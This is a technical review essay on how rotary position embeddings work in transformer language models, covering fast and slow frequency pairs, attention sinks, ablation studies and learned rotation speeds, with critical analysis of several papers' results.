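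BOS key: (−4.1)(−2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) ≈ +24.9.

After division by √256, these are the contributions of −5.3 and +1.6 given earlier.

This channel does little more than separate BOS from other tokens, since ordinary tokens have nearly the same vectors. It is therefore semantic only in a weak sense. The head's only word-specific behaviour is detecting an apostrophe, which Barbero and colleagues attribute to the fast pairs.

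Pair 119 turns by about 94 degrees over 8,000 tokens, which they consider fairly stable, though they expect the mechanism to break in longer texts. The published vectors let us estimate where. Under the paper's rotation convention, BOS contributes

(24.9 cos *r*θ + 22.9 sin *r*θ) / 16

at a distance of *r* tokens. The table compares this with the contribution of an ordinary key at the same distance.

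| Distance (tokens) | BOS key | Ordinary key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | −5.34 |
| 4,000 | 2.11 | −8.77 |
| 8,000 | 1.32 | −6.61 |
| 11,270 | 0.00 | −1.54 |
| 12,000 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| 14,000 | −1.13 | 3.30 |

The BOS signal changes sign at about 11,270 tokens, well beyond Gemma's context of 8,192. The head's default survives slightly longer, because the ordinary keys are still lower at that point. Just before 12,000 tokens, ordinary keys near the start of the text overtake BOS. (Rotating in the opposite direction would move the change of sign to about 4,030 tokens, so anyone repeating the calculation should check the convention.)

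Within the context, pair 119's slow rotation helps the head attend to BOS. Counting only this pair, a query at position 8,000 would give BOS about 41 percent of its attention, compared with 11 percent if the pair did not rotate. Without rotation, each of the 8,000 ordinary keys would score −5.3, but rotation lowers the scores of those in the middle of the text to as low as −8.8.

### Why a rotating match must eventually fail

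Theorem 6.1 of Barbero and colleagues generalises the problem with BOS. If the text is long enough, a head with a single rotating pair cannot keep its weight on a target token as close to one as desired wherever that token sits.

The multiples of the pair's speed come arbitrarily close to every angle, so any token with a nonzero key has a positive logit at some distances and a negative one at others. If the target's logit is positive, the proof moves the target to a distance where its logit is negative. If the target still has the highest logit, all the others are negative too, and moving one of those tokens to a distance where its logit is positive makes it overtake the target. Once another token has a higher logit, the target can get at most half the weight.

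Barbero and colleagues prove this for one pair, but it also holds for any number of rotating pairs. For a fixed query and key, the logit is a sum of cosines of the distance, and each cosine averages to zero over a long enough range. So unless the logit is zero everywhere, it is positive at some distances and negative at others. An unrotated pair adds a constant, which does not average to zero, so a logit that includes one can keep the same sign at every distance.

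The theorem gives no figure for how long the text must be. Pair 119 makes a full turn in about 30,600 tokens. The slowest pair in Llama 3 8B takes about 2.6 million, so a query and key aligned in that pair would keep a positive score until they were about 640,000 tokens apart. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this is why a larger base helps with long texts. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair would make about two full turns in the 128,000-token context of Llama 3.1.

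### Training without the slowest rotations

If the slow pairs carry content, a model should do at least as well when they do not rotate. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction *p* of the pairs.

They trained Gemma 2B from scratch on English Wikipedia and, separately, on FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following examples. Each run had 10,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. The table shows validation perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The base is 10,000 unless the row lists another value.

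| Position encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| RoPE | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| 0.75-RoPE (slowest quarter unrotated) | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| 0.25-RoPE (slowest three quarters unrotated) | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| Reversed 0.75-RoPE (fastest quarter unrotated) | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Partial RoPE, 0.75 (an older scheme with some unrotated coordinates) | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |

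The 0.75-RoPE model has the lowest perplexity in both columns, but it beats RoPE by only 0.5 percent on Wikipedia and 0.01 percent on FlanV2. The table gives one figure per setting and no estimate of the variation between runs, so it is stronger evidence that the slowest quarter of the pairs can do without rotation than that removing the rotation helps. On Wikipedia, the 0.25-RoPE model closes 83 percent of the gap between NoPE and RoPE, so rotating only the fastest quarter provides most of the benefit.

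The reversed model, which left the fastest quarter of pairs unrotated, weakens the argument that the slow pairs carry meaning. Its perplexity on Wikipedia was 4.4592, also no worse than RoPE's 4.4627, though it was 0.4 percent worse on FlanV2. Barbero and colleagues emphasise that removing the slowest rotations worked better than removing the fastest, which favours their view, but by a small margin. If harmless removal were enough to show that pairs carry meaning, the Wikipedia result would show it for the fastest pairs too. It is not enough, because a model trained from scratch can adapt to whichever rotations it has.

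The result also casts some doubt on the claim that previous-token heads need the fastest pairs. In the reversed model, no pair turns faster than 0.1 radians per token. If the parts of a head's queries and keys are no longer than 10, as in the diagonal head of Gemma 7B, and its queries and keys are constant, the previous token's logit could exceed the average of its two neighbours' logits by at most 0.23. That would limit the previous token's weight to 39 percent. The model may have had longer vectors, blurrier previous-token heads or another way of finding the previous token, and we can't tell which from its perplexity.

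### The high-norm band

Removing rotation from a trained model tests more directly what the model uses. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) did this in several model families in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*. They also measured where the high-norm band lies. For each token in each head, they found the pair with the longest key part. They then took the most common pair across tokens and averaged that pair's number over all heads and layers.

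The table gives their results on Wikipedia text, with sequences of 4,096 tokens. Pair numbers run from 0 to 127 in Gemma and from 0 to 63 in the other models. The fourth column is calculated from the measured pair. The last four columns give the perplexity when only the stated share of pairs, starting with the fastest, keeps rotating.

| Model | Predicted pair | Measured pair | Band's turn over the training length | 100% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
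|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 107 | 116.7 | 106° | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 | over 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49 | 53.5 | 106° | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 43.4 | 64° | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 51.0 | 39° | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 |
| Phi-3 Small | 36 | 36.7 | 171° | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 | over 100 |

Oka and colleagues conclude that pairs slower than the band contribute little through their rotation. In Llama 3, stopping the rotation of the slowest quarter doesn't change perplexity. But those 16 pairs turn by at most 12 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so stopping them barely alters the model. Stopping the slowest half also affects the band and some pairs that make almost a full turn, and perplexity rises to 84.5. In Llama 3.1, which already slows many of these pairs, stopping the slowest half raises perplexity only to 5.53.

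Gemma and Llama 2 fail at 75 percent because their smaller base puts the band, along with pairs that turn by up to 235 degrees during the test, in the slowest quarter. These models clearly depend on some slow rotations, but this alone doesn't prove that they use them to track position. A pair that carries only content would also work less well without rotation if training had made its queries and keys line up after a typical amount of rotation.

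The Phi-3 result needs a different explanation. Oka and colleagues attribute it to the model's block-sparse attention, which skips many pairs of tokens and, they argue, makes the model rely more on its slow rotations. But the pairs affected by the 90 percent setting turn by only about one degree over the whole test. It is hard to see how removing such a small rotation could raise perplexity from 2.84 to 46, or why removing several times as much at 75 percent makes almost no further difference. A fault in the modified attention code would explain both results. They also say that heads in Llama and Gemma share keys and so have more redundancy, but each head in Gemma 7B has its own keys.

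### Where the band should be

To explain the band's location, Oka and colleagues ask which pair varies most with position during training. Let *L* be the training length, ω the pair's speed, and *x* = ω*L* its total turn over that length. If the position *m* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *L*, the variance of cos(*m*ω) is

V(x) = 1/2 + sin(2x)/(4x) − (sin x / x)².

A very slow pair hardly moves, so its variance is near zero. A fast pair completes many turns and has a variance near one half. The maximum, 0.54, is at *x* ≈ 3.66 radians, or 0.58 of a turn. Choosing the pair with the closest speed gives the predicted number

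j* ≈ (d/2) log_base(L / 3.66).

This is hard to reconcile with a purely semantic reading of the band. Distance affects the slowest pair least, so a band that carried only semantic information should lie there, but in Llama 3 it lies around pair 43, with 20 slower pairs available. The derivation instead favors pairs that vary more with position, which suggests that slow pairs may also encode coarse position.

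The measured bands do not fit that explanation well either. They are slower than predicted by a factor of 2 in Gemma and Llama 2, 3.3 in Llama 3 and 5.4 in Qwen3. Oka and colleagues report that the measured pair number is about 1.1 times the predicted one, but speed falls exponentially with pair number, so a small difference in pair number is a large difference in speed. The predicted band turns 210 degrees over the training length, while the measured bands turn between 39 and 171 degrees. At the speed of Llama 3's band, the variance is about 5 percent of its maximum. The bands lie between the pairs that vary most and those that vary least.

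Oka and colleagues also trained twelve small models, combining training lengths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens with four bases. They compared the formula only with the three models whose base equalled the training length, where it predicts pair 59 and they measured 60.3 to 60.5. For the other nine, the formula is off by 4 to 18 pairs out of 64. The largest error is for a base of 1,000,000 and a length of 2,048, where the formula predicts pair 29 and the measured average is 11.6. A pair at that position turns once every 77 tokens, which is too fast to call slow. The average could combine heads that have fast bands with heads that have slow ones, but the formula is at best a rough guide.

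In the experiments, the band formed early in training. It was absent after the first of 205 passes through the data, visible by the sixth, and stable from then on. It also stayed in nearly the same place when developers later extended a model's context by changing its rotation speeds.

When Shi and colleagues removed one pair at a time, they also found a prominent band among the middle and slow pairs. The heads that depended on both this band and faster pairs often had weaker retrieval tendencies, which would be unexpected if the band mainly matched content.

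### Large values that most tokens share

A high-norm band could hold information that differs between tokens, or a large vector that is nearly the same for all of them. Only the first could be used to tell one word from another.

Jin, Mei and colleagues favour the first in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025). They call a coordinate of a head's queries or keys massive if its norm over all tokens is more than five times the head's average. They found these coordinates concentrated in slow pairs in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other RoPE models. They found no such concentration in the values, or in GPT-2, OPT and other models without RoPE. The large values are present before the rotation, so the model must have learned them during training.

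They then replaced the largest coordinate in each head with an average while the model processed its prompt. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy before and after this change.

| Task | Original (%) | Largest values replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 76.9 | 4.0 |
| IMDB (positive or negative review) | 95.4 | 11.0 |
| Finding a 6-digit passkey in a short text | 100 | 9.0 |
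| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| Facts about sports | 95.0 | 74.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the massive values are crucial for understanding the context but much less important for recalling facts. They take this as evidence that slow pairs hold rich semantic content.

The damage is severe, but it doesn't show what the values carry. Guessing would score about 50 percent on the reviews, so a score of 11 percent suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Its output on this task also became highly repetitive. The control replaced the smallest coordinates, which contribute little to any logit, so replacing almost any large coordinate might have done more damage. Replacing a coordinate also removes content and position together, as zeroing a pair does.

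*Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) points towards the second possibility. Jonasson averaged each head's queries and keys over tokens and studied the angle between the two averages in every pair. The longer a pair's average vector was, the less its angle varied from token to token. Large slow pairs therefore behave mostly like fixed vectors, except on a few tokens.

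Jonasson calls a pair a rotary offset feature if its average contribution is lower at every later distance in the context than at distance zero. This requires the pair to make less than one full turn over the context length *P*, so its speed must be below 2π/*P*. The angle φ from the query to the key must also satisfy

φ > π + Pθ/2.

The contribution of such a pair starts out negative or falling, reaches a minimum, and does not return to its starting value before the context ends. In Llama 2 7B, only 28 percent of the pairs are slow enough for this, but they include 95 percent of the pairs whose average key is longer than 6. About 72 percent of these long keys also meet the condition on the angle, or 84 percent if it is relaxed by 0.1 radians.

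One head in Phi-1, a small model for writing code, attends mainly to the last few tokens. It uses several faster pairs, but their combined score peaks again at some long distances. A slow pair's contribution to the score starts at about −35 and falls with distance. Over the first 50 tokens this contribution is nearly constant and makes no difference to the attention weights, but further back it suppresses the unwanted peaks. This role is positional, although the pair is slow and has the largest norm in the head.

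The same pair also directs attention to two tokens, the end-of-text marker and the first line break. Out of more than 800 tokens, only these two have keys that give a positive score in that pair. Gemma's apostrophe head works similarly. Its ordinary query and key in pair 119 are 233 degrees apart, just above Jonasson's bound of 228 degrees, and their contribution returns to its starting value only after about 8,960 tokens.

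Rotation can produce this default attention but is probably not its cause. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that making one token attend only to itself in every layer caused that token to attract more attention in all five models tested, without a BOS token.

Jonasson's angles are also evidence about the fast pairs. In Phi-1, the heads with the longest average keys in the fastest pair have query-key angles of about one radian. Since that pair turns by one radian per token, its score peaks at the previous token, as in the theoretical construction.

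### Removing the rotation after training

Both interpretations have to account for models that recover after all their rotation is removed. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduced DroPE, which trains a model with RoPE, switches it to NoPE, and then briefly trains it further at its original context length. A half-billion-parameter model trained on 14 billion tokens with RoPE and 2 billion without matched the perplexity of one that used RoPE for all 16 billion. A model trained without rotation from the start did worse.

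Gelberg and colleagues argue that the order matters because NoPE heads are slow to learn positional patterns. At the start of training, token embeddings are small and similar, so a NoPE head attends almost evenly and gets only a weak signal about position. The researchers measured smaller gradients towards diagonal and previous-token patterns in NoPE models than in RoPE models. Rotation may therefore help a model learn positional patterns that it can later produce without rotation.

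DroPE also helped with long texts. After 20 billion tokens of further training, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long-context tasks, compared with 21.9 for the best method that kept the rotation and rescaled its speeds. Gelberg and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that heads use the fast pairs for position and the slow pairs for meaning. Rescaling methods mostly leave the fast pairs alone and slow the slow ones further, which should preserve positional heads and disturb semantic heads at long distances. Gelberg and colleagues show this effect in one head of each kind in Qwen2.5 0.5B. But slowing a pair would also disturb a head that used it to judge rough distance, so the example doesn't show whether the slow pairs carry meaning or coarse position.

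Some of the massive values remain after rotation is removed. In the DroPE version of Llama 2 7B, about 39 percent fewer query coordinates and 11 percent fewer key coordinates exceed the threshold, while the number of value coordinates above it is unchanged. The model also relies on the massive values less. In a small test with 20 prompts, replacing the largest coordinates reduced the original model's passkey retrieval from 100 percent to zero, but the DroPE version's stayed at 60 percent. A model can therefore learn to find information in its context without depending on these values, even if Llama 2 depended on them when trained with RoPE.

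## Whether fast means position and slow means meaning

A common summary of RoPE is that fast pairs carry position and slow pairs carry meaning. The argument behind it has four steps:

1. Only fast pairs change enough from one token to the next to pick out a single offset.
2. Trained heads that attend to a single offset depend on their fast pairs.
3. Slow pairs hardly change with distance.
4. Slow pairs therefore carry meaning.

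Because of how the rotation works, a head needs fast pairs to pick out an exact offset when its vectors have ordinary lengths. Stopping six fast pairs from rotating also broke the strongest previous-token heads in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The link between slow pairs and meaning is less certain, because Gemma 7B's slow pairs hardly change within a paragraph but do change over a long document. Even a pair that never rotated might not carry meaning, since it could add the same amount to every key's score or mainly mark the BOS token, as one pair does in Gemma's apostrophe head.

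### Positional and symbolic heads

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defends the division of labour between fast and slow frequencies, and defines positional and symbolic behaviour exactly. For a given query, let a(k, j) be the logit the head would give to token *k*'s vector if that vector stood at position *j*. The head's actual logits are a(j, j). The head acts positionally if the logit at a position stays the same whichever token's vector is there, so that a(k, j) = a(j, j) for all earlier tokens. It acts symbolically if a vector's logit stays the same wherever the vector is placed, so that a(j, k) = a(j, j).

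A NoPE head is symbolic on every input. A head is positional if its keys are all identical, as they are in the theoretical previous-token head. The definition of positional holds the query fixed, so it doesn't require constant queries. Llama's L14H26 may therefore not meet it, because its keys are less nearly constant than its queries.

Urrutia and colleagues proved that a head can be both only if its attention is uniform. Their bound is

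variance of the logits ≤ P + S,

where P is the average of (a(k, j) − a(j, j))² over all *j* and *k*, and S is the average of (a(j, k) − a(j, j))².

A focused head cannot be both positional and symbolic. The proof takes two random earlier tokens, *j* and *k*, and gets from *j*'s logit to *k*'s in two steps. The first step replaces *j*'s vector with *k*'s at position *j*, and P measures how much this changes the logit. The second moves *k*'s vector from position *j* to its own position, and S measures that change. If neither step ever changes the logit, all the earlier tokens have the same logit, so the head is not focused. A focused head can be neither positional nor symbolic, like the apostrophe head, which depends on both position and content.

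### Scores for each pair

Urrutia and colleagues turned these definitions into two scores and applied them to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen2 0.5B and 1.5B. They prompt each model with a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, one per line ("Alice likes the color Red"), then ask about one person and stop just before the answer. They swap two of the lines and compare the final token's average attention to each of the two places before and after the swap. A head gets a high position score if each place keeps its average, and a high symbol score if the averages move with the lines. Both scores are cosine similarities of at most 1, and a head that attends evenly gets 1 on both. To score a single pair, they compute the attention weights from that pair's logits alone.

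Slow pairs behaved symbolically, while moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. At the highest speeds, some heads had high positional and symbolic scores, which by the theorem implies nearly uniform attention. In Gemma 2 2B, early layers were more positional and late layers more symbolic. The scores also depended on the question, so the labels describe how a head behaves on a particular input. Heads were mostly symbolic when the question was about the first line, and gradually became mostly positional as it moved to later lines.

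The scores that show near-uniform attention at the highest speeds could not have detected a previous-token pattern, so they are not evidence against the finding that previous-token heads rely on the fastest pairs. They use attention from the final token, and the token before it belongs to the answer template, some 20 tokens after the last name and colour. A perfect previous-token head would put almost all its weight on that template token, and the scores would reflect only the remaining weight.

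Averaging over a line also hides the effect of the fastest pairs. A line takes about six tokens if each word and the line break is one token, and the fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, so the average covers nearly a whole turn. Suppose every key is identical and a single pair of strength 1 determines the attention. At 1 radian per token, the weights of individual tokens differ by up to a factor of 7.4, but the averages of six-token lines differ by at most 10 percent, and the pair would get a symbolic score of at least 0.995. At 0.1 radians per token, the line averages differ by up to a factor of 7.2, and the symbolic score can fall to 0.27. By these scores, the slower pair would count as positional and the faster one as both positional and symbolic, even though position alone determines the attention in each case.

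Low norm could produce the same result. Most heads have little norm in the fastest pairs, and a pair with tiny logits gives nearly uniform attention whatever its speed. A test for offset 1 would have to score single tokens and swap the ones next to the query. The random-token prompts used by Cheng and colleagues are closer to such a test.

The high symbolic scores of slow pairs also need careful interpretation. Gemma 2 2B's slowest pair turns by less than 10 degrees over the 256 lines, so moving a key barely changes its logit, and the pair scores high almost automatically. It is more informative that attention from slow pairs moves when the lines are swapped. In the head that Urrutia and colleagues examine most closely, the first in layer 12, it follows the swapped lines, so those pairs must respond to something in the lines rather than merely add a constant. This is good evidence that slow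 pairs can carry content, at least in a prompt of about 1,500 tokens, but it doesn't rule out that they carry coarse position over longer distances.

### Heads with only one pair

Urrutia and colleagues also trained very small models on two tasks. Each model had one layer, one head and one frequency pair. In the index task, the model sees 32 tokens and then a number, and must return the token at that position. In the retrieval task, it sees a list of symbols with attached integers and must return the integer for a given symbol. They trained a separate model for each of ten rotation speeds, from no rotation to one full turn over the 33-token sequence.

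The speed largely determined which task a model could learn. Slow pairs did badly on the index task and faster ones did badly on retrieval. The theory predicts this. A symbolic head gives the same output when the earlier tokens change places, so it cannot return the token at a requested position. A positional head cannot follow a symbol to a new place. (The second proof assumes a simple head, because a sufficiently elaborate network after the attention layer can get round it.)

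In the trained index models, the keys converged on a single direction and the queries encoded the requested position as an angle. This is close to the theoretical previous-token head, except that the requested position can differ between queries. When the pair rotated too slowly, accuracy fell most for answers in the middle of the sequence, where a broad peak has competing positions on both sides instead of only one.

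The retrieval task is unusually hard for a rotating pair because all 16 symbols must fit in a single plane. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring symbols are 22.5 degrees apart, and a pair that turns further than that over the text can match the wrong symbol. Even the slowest pair in Gemma 7B turns more than 22.5 degrees over 8,192 tokens. But real heads can use many pairs to separate symbols much better, so the toy model exaggerates how much a little rotation harms content matching.

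"Fast" also means something different in these experiments, where the highest speed is only 0.19 radians per token. The theoretical solution to the index task uses a pair that makes half a turn over a text of *n* tokens, or π/*n* radians per token. For Gemma 7B's full context of 8,192 tokens, this is 0.00038 radians per token, about the speed of the model's pair 110 of 128. By the paper's construction, a purely positional task over that context would therefore use one of Gemma's slow pairs.

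A third task shows this more directly. The target symbol appears more than once, and the model must return the integer attached to its last appearance. No model with a single pair solved this, but models with one unrotated pair and one rotating pair did, provided the rotating pair did not turn too fast. The unrotated pair finds the matching symbols, and the rotating pair, though slow, uses position to favour the more recent match.

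### Matching speed to distance

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie reject the division into fast pairs for position and slow pairs for meaning. They argue that slow pairs also encode position, only more coarsely, and that training favours speeds that match the lengths of the dependencies in the data. They found that the energy in Qwen2.5 1.5B is nearly even across pairs at random initialisation and concentrates in the slow pairs only during training, so the architecture alone does not explain the concentration.

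Their theory describes the data by how much a prediction depends on information at each distance *r*. The width *W* is the greatest distance that matters. A pair turning at speed θ separates distance *r* from distance 0 by

1 − cos(*r*θ),

which they call its positional contrast. Contrast rises with distance for half a turn and then falls, so a pair can put distances in order only up to π/θ tokens. They require this range to cover the whole width, which means θ ≤ π/*W*.

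Their Theorem 1 states that, among the speeds that meet this requirement, θ = π/*W* gives the greatest average contrast. The proof uses the derivative of the contrast with respect to θ, which is *r* sin(*r*θ) and is positive as long as *r*θ is between 0 and π. A faster pair therefore gives more contrast until it reaches the limit.

The limit therefore determines the best speed. Without it, the best speed for the data in the main experiment would be 2π/*W*, twice as fast. A head with several pairs may not need the limit, since other pairs can resolve the ambiguity of a fast one. The theorem supports the 1/*W* scaling more convincingly than the constant π.

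To test this, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie generated sequences of 4,096 numbers divided into blocks. The numbers in a block share a hidden value of +1 or −1, with independent noise added to each. They trained a two-layer network with one head per layer to output the number 16 places back, varied the block length *B* from 32 to 2,048, and measured the second layer's effective frequency (its energy-weighted average speed). This frequency fell as the blocks got longer, and fitting the curve *c*/*B* gave *c* = 3.02, close to π. The fitted speeds run from 0.094 radians per token for the shortest blocks to 0.0015 for the longest. If energy were spread evenly across the frequencies, the effective frequency would be about 0.01, so training seems to have moved energy towards faster frequencies for short blocks and slower ones for long blocks.

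The fit is impressive, but the task is odd in that the target is always exactly 16 places back. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie say that a dependency at a fixed gap *g* should favour a speed of about 1/*g*, which would be the same for every block length. Their prediction for this experiment instead uses the distance over which the numbers remain correlated. The network, which trained for only 200 steps, may also have relied on this correlation, estimating the block's hidden value from many nearby numbers without locating the target. The experiment shows that the data can shift which speeds a head uses, but the theory did not specify beforehand which of the two distances would matter.

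They also trained 12-layer language models on synthetic mathematics problems that needed 2, 5 or 10 operations. Problems with more operations spread the relevant information over longer distances, and the models trained on them had lower effective frequencies across layers. But these problems were also longer and more complex, so width was not the only thing that changed.

The two accounts agree about the previous token. If the only relevant distance is 1, the best speed is π radians per token, and the fastest pair in RoPE, at 1 radian per token, comes closest. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie use this to explain why key-value lookup can produce energy in fast pairs even when the list is long. The model finds the right key by its content and needs position only to link each key to the value beside it. They describe natural language as a mixture of many widths, so they expect some energy in fast pairs,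 for local structure, and more in slow pairs.

Slowing all the pairs in a trained model can also shift its attention to more distant tokens. In another experiment, a small network learned to attend to the middle of a list of eight items and labels, which was also a fixed distance from the query. On a list twice as long, it kept attending at the old distance. When the researchers halved every pair's rotation speed, its attention moved towards the new middle. The same change would move a previous-token head's peak from offset 1 to offset 2. This may partly explain why Llama 2 7B became less accurate at arithmetic, even within its original context length, when the researchers slowed all its pairs.

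### Distance or sharpness

Matching speed to distance works poorly for a head that must find an exact offset far back. For an offset of 500 tokens, the theory gives a speed of about 0.006 radians per token. A pair turning that slowly can indicate the general area, but the head needs fast pairs to distinguish the token 500 places back from its neighbours, just as it does at offset 1.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, have a theorem that makes this distinction. Their task is to decide whether a marked token lies inside a given window of positions. Weight each pair's speed by its share of the total strength and call the result the average speed. They prove that a successful head must satisfy

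average speed ≥ C / (*g* + 1),

where *g* is the number of tokens between the window's edge and the point at which the head must reliably answer "outside". The constant C depends on the query and key vectors and the length of the text, but not on where the window is or how wide it is. A head with a sharp cut-off therefore needs more speed wherever the cut-off lies.

In a trained one-head model, the active pairs were fast for a window one token wide and became slower as the window widened to 32, 128 and 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the average speed, but it doesn't prove that wide windows need slow pairs, so the shift towards slow pairs is an experimental result. For a window of width *W*, the bound holds automatically if every pair is slower than π/(*W* + 1), because an average cannot exceed its largest member. If any pair is faster, the bound becomes looser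 by a constant.

Sharpness also complicates the use of attention patterns themselves as evidence. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *Beyond Position*, applied a Fourier transform to the attention weights of several models along the text. They found that low frequencies held 60 to 80 percent of the power and that heads specialised in local or global attention. The specialisation fits the idea that heads work at different distances, but these are not the frequencies of rotary pairs. Their low band extends to 0.79 radians per token, which includes all but two of Llama 3 8B's 64 pairs and all but four of Gemma 7B's 128. A perfect previous-token head would not stand out at high frequencies either, because a single spike has equal power at every frequency. (One of their comparisons is also mislabelled: they describe GPT-2 as having no position encoding, although it adds learned position vectors.)

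### Letting the model learn its speeds

If slow pairs work best as content channels, a model that can adjust the rotation speed of its pairs should stop the slow ones from rotating. *LeRoPE* tests this by making the speed of each pair a learned parameter, shared by every head and layer. The models have 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters and 32 pairs per head, and start with ordinary RoPE speeds.

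Training left the fastest pairs close to their starting speeds or made them slightly faster. It slowed the middle pairs and pushed most of the slow ones towards zero. The same profile appeared across model sizes and random seeds, and in models trained on Python code. With longer training texts, the learned speeds began to depart from RoPE's further down the range. These results support the division of labour fairly well, since rotation seems useful in the fast pairs and unhelpful in most of the slow ones.

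The benefit was small, however. At 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary RoPE needed 3.4 percent more compute to reach the same loss. In a 217-million-parameter model, just stopping the slowest quarter of the pairs from rotating gave about a tenth of the improvement, while raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 gave roughly 60 percent. Stopping the slowest three quarters raised the loss 0.017 nats above ordinary RoPE's, about nine times the variation between seeds. That model had no rotating pair with a wavelength above about 50 tokens, so the models benefit from some rotation much slower than previous-token heads need.

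Wang and colleagues let each head learn its own rotation speeds. Heads that shared keys also shared speeds. One head that relied on fast pairs learned to rotate them faster, and another that relied on slow pairs learned to rotate them more slowly. Deeper layers learned lower speeds on average. We would expect this if different heads need different kinds of positional information, but it doesn't show what the slow heads use their slow pairs for.

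The two studies differ on whether separate rotation speeds help. In *LeRoPE*, learning speeds for each head and layer did no better than sharing them. In *AdaRoPE*, a 430-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.663 with separate speeds, 2.685 with shared speeds and 2.692 with ordinary RoPE. But *AdaRoPE* also learns how sharply each head should focus as the text gets longer. Without that feature, separate speeds gave a loss of 2.683, so most of the improvement depended on having both. The results could be compatible if separate speeds help mainly when heads can also adjust their focus.

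### The slow pair that kept rotating

One slow pair in the *LeRoPE* models kept rotating. Its average contribution to the logits was large and depended almost entirely on distance. The table gives its learned speed in six models trained on web text.

| Parameters | Training length (tokens) | Speed (radians per token) | Wavelength (tokens) | Turn over the training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 217 million | 2,048 | 0.00148 | 4,243 | 174° |
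| 217 million | 4,096 | 0.00066 | 9,482 | 156° |
| 217 million | 8,192 | 0.00035 | 18,098 | 163° |
| 608 million | 2,048 | 0.00146 | 4,308 | 171° |
| 1.34 billion | 2,048 | 0.00147 | 4,286 | 172° |
| 2.52 billion | 2,048 | 0.00151 | 4,170 | 177° |

In every model, the pair makes slightly less than half a turn over the training length. This speed is close to the one Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie's theorem gives when the width is the whole training text, and to the one in Urrutia and colleagues' construction for the index task. Neither result was used to set the speeds.

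Zeroing this pair in a trained model raised the loss by 0.762 nats, compared with at most 0.069 for any other pair. Zeroing a pair can also remove content, but another experiment changed only the rotation. The pair lowers logits within the training length but begins to raise them beyond it, and the models did much worse on longer texts. Slowing only this pair to fit the longer text prevented most of the damage. The pair turns by less than a tenth of a degree per token, so it could not help a head distinguish offset 1 from offset 2.

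Models of the same size with fixed RoPE speeds had no such dominant pair. Their positional contributions were much smaller and spread over several pairs. The closest evidence for released models is Jonasson's work on slow pairs that can suppress distant tokens.

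## Whether previous-token heads need the rotary phase

The strongest previous-token heads in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 7B depend on their rotation, but a model that had never had it might have found the previous token in some other way. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- **Dependence:** a trained head stops working when it loses the rotary phase.
- **Preference:** training finds solutions that use the phase sooner than it finds others.
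- **Necessity:** no head can pick out the previous token without the phase.

Li found good evidence for dependence, weaker evidence for preference, and evidence against necessity. These results come from one single-author preprint, and the tests of preference and necessity use very small models. However, Li wrote down the predictions for the training experiments in advance and reports the ones that failed.

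A pair of strength *A* and phase φ has a cosine coefficient a = *A* cos φ and a sine coefficient b = *A* sin φ. Li's intervention sets b to zero in every pair of a head, which leaves only phases of 0 and 180 degrees. The scores of a past token and a future token at the same distance differ only through b:

logit(r) − logit(−r) = Σ_k 2 b_k sin(rθ_k).

Without b, the head's kernel is therefore symmetric between past and future.

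### Deleting the sine component from trained heads

Li applied this change to every head of three models, one head at a time, and measured the loss on a task that requires induction. Two of the models are from EleutherAI's Pythia family, which has public checkpoints from throughout training. Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates, so a head in the 410-million-parameter model has eight rotating pairs. The table shows the head with the largest effect in each model. The last two columns convert the losses into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives the correct token.

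| Model | Head | Rank by previous-token attention | Loss before | Loss after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | L5H2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 | 59% | 11% |
| Pythia 1.4B | L1H11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 57% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | L14H26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 74% | 40% |

In each of the three models, the most damaging head was one of the two with the most previous-token attention. If the effects were unrelated to previous-token attention, the chance of this happening in all three models would be about 1 in 75 million. L14H26 is also the Llama head that lost most of its previous-token attention when Cheng and colleagues stopped six of its fast pairs from rotating.

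The change makes induction much worse in Pythia 410M and moderately worse in the other two models. Li's abstract says that it "eliminates induction", which is too strong, because blind guessing over Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, far above 2.24.

Some of the damage may also come from where the head attends after the change. In the ten-pair example, deleting the sine component moved the peak from the previous token to the current one. A head altered this way would copy each token's own identity into the place where later heads read the previous token's identity. At the second "Marta", the induction head would then attend to the first "Marta" instead of "Lindqvist". This could do more harm than removing the whole head, and comparing the losses from the two changes would test that.

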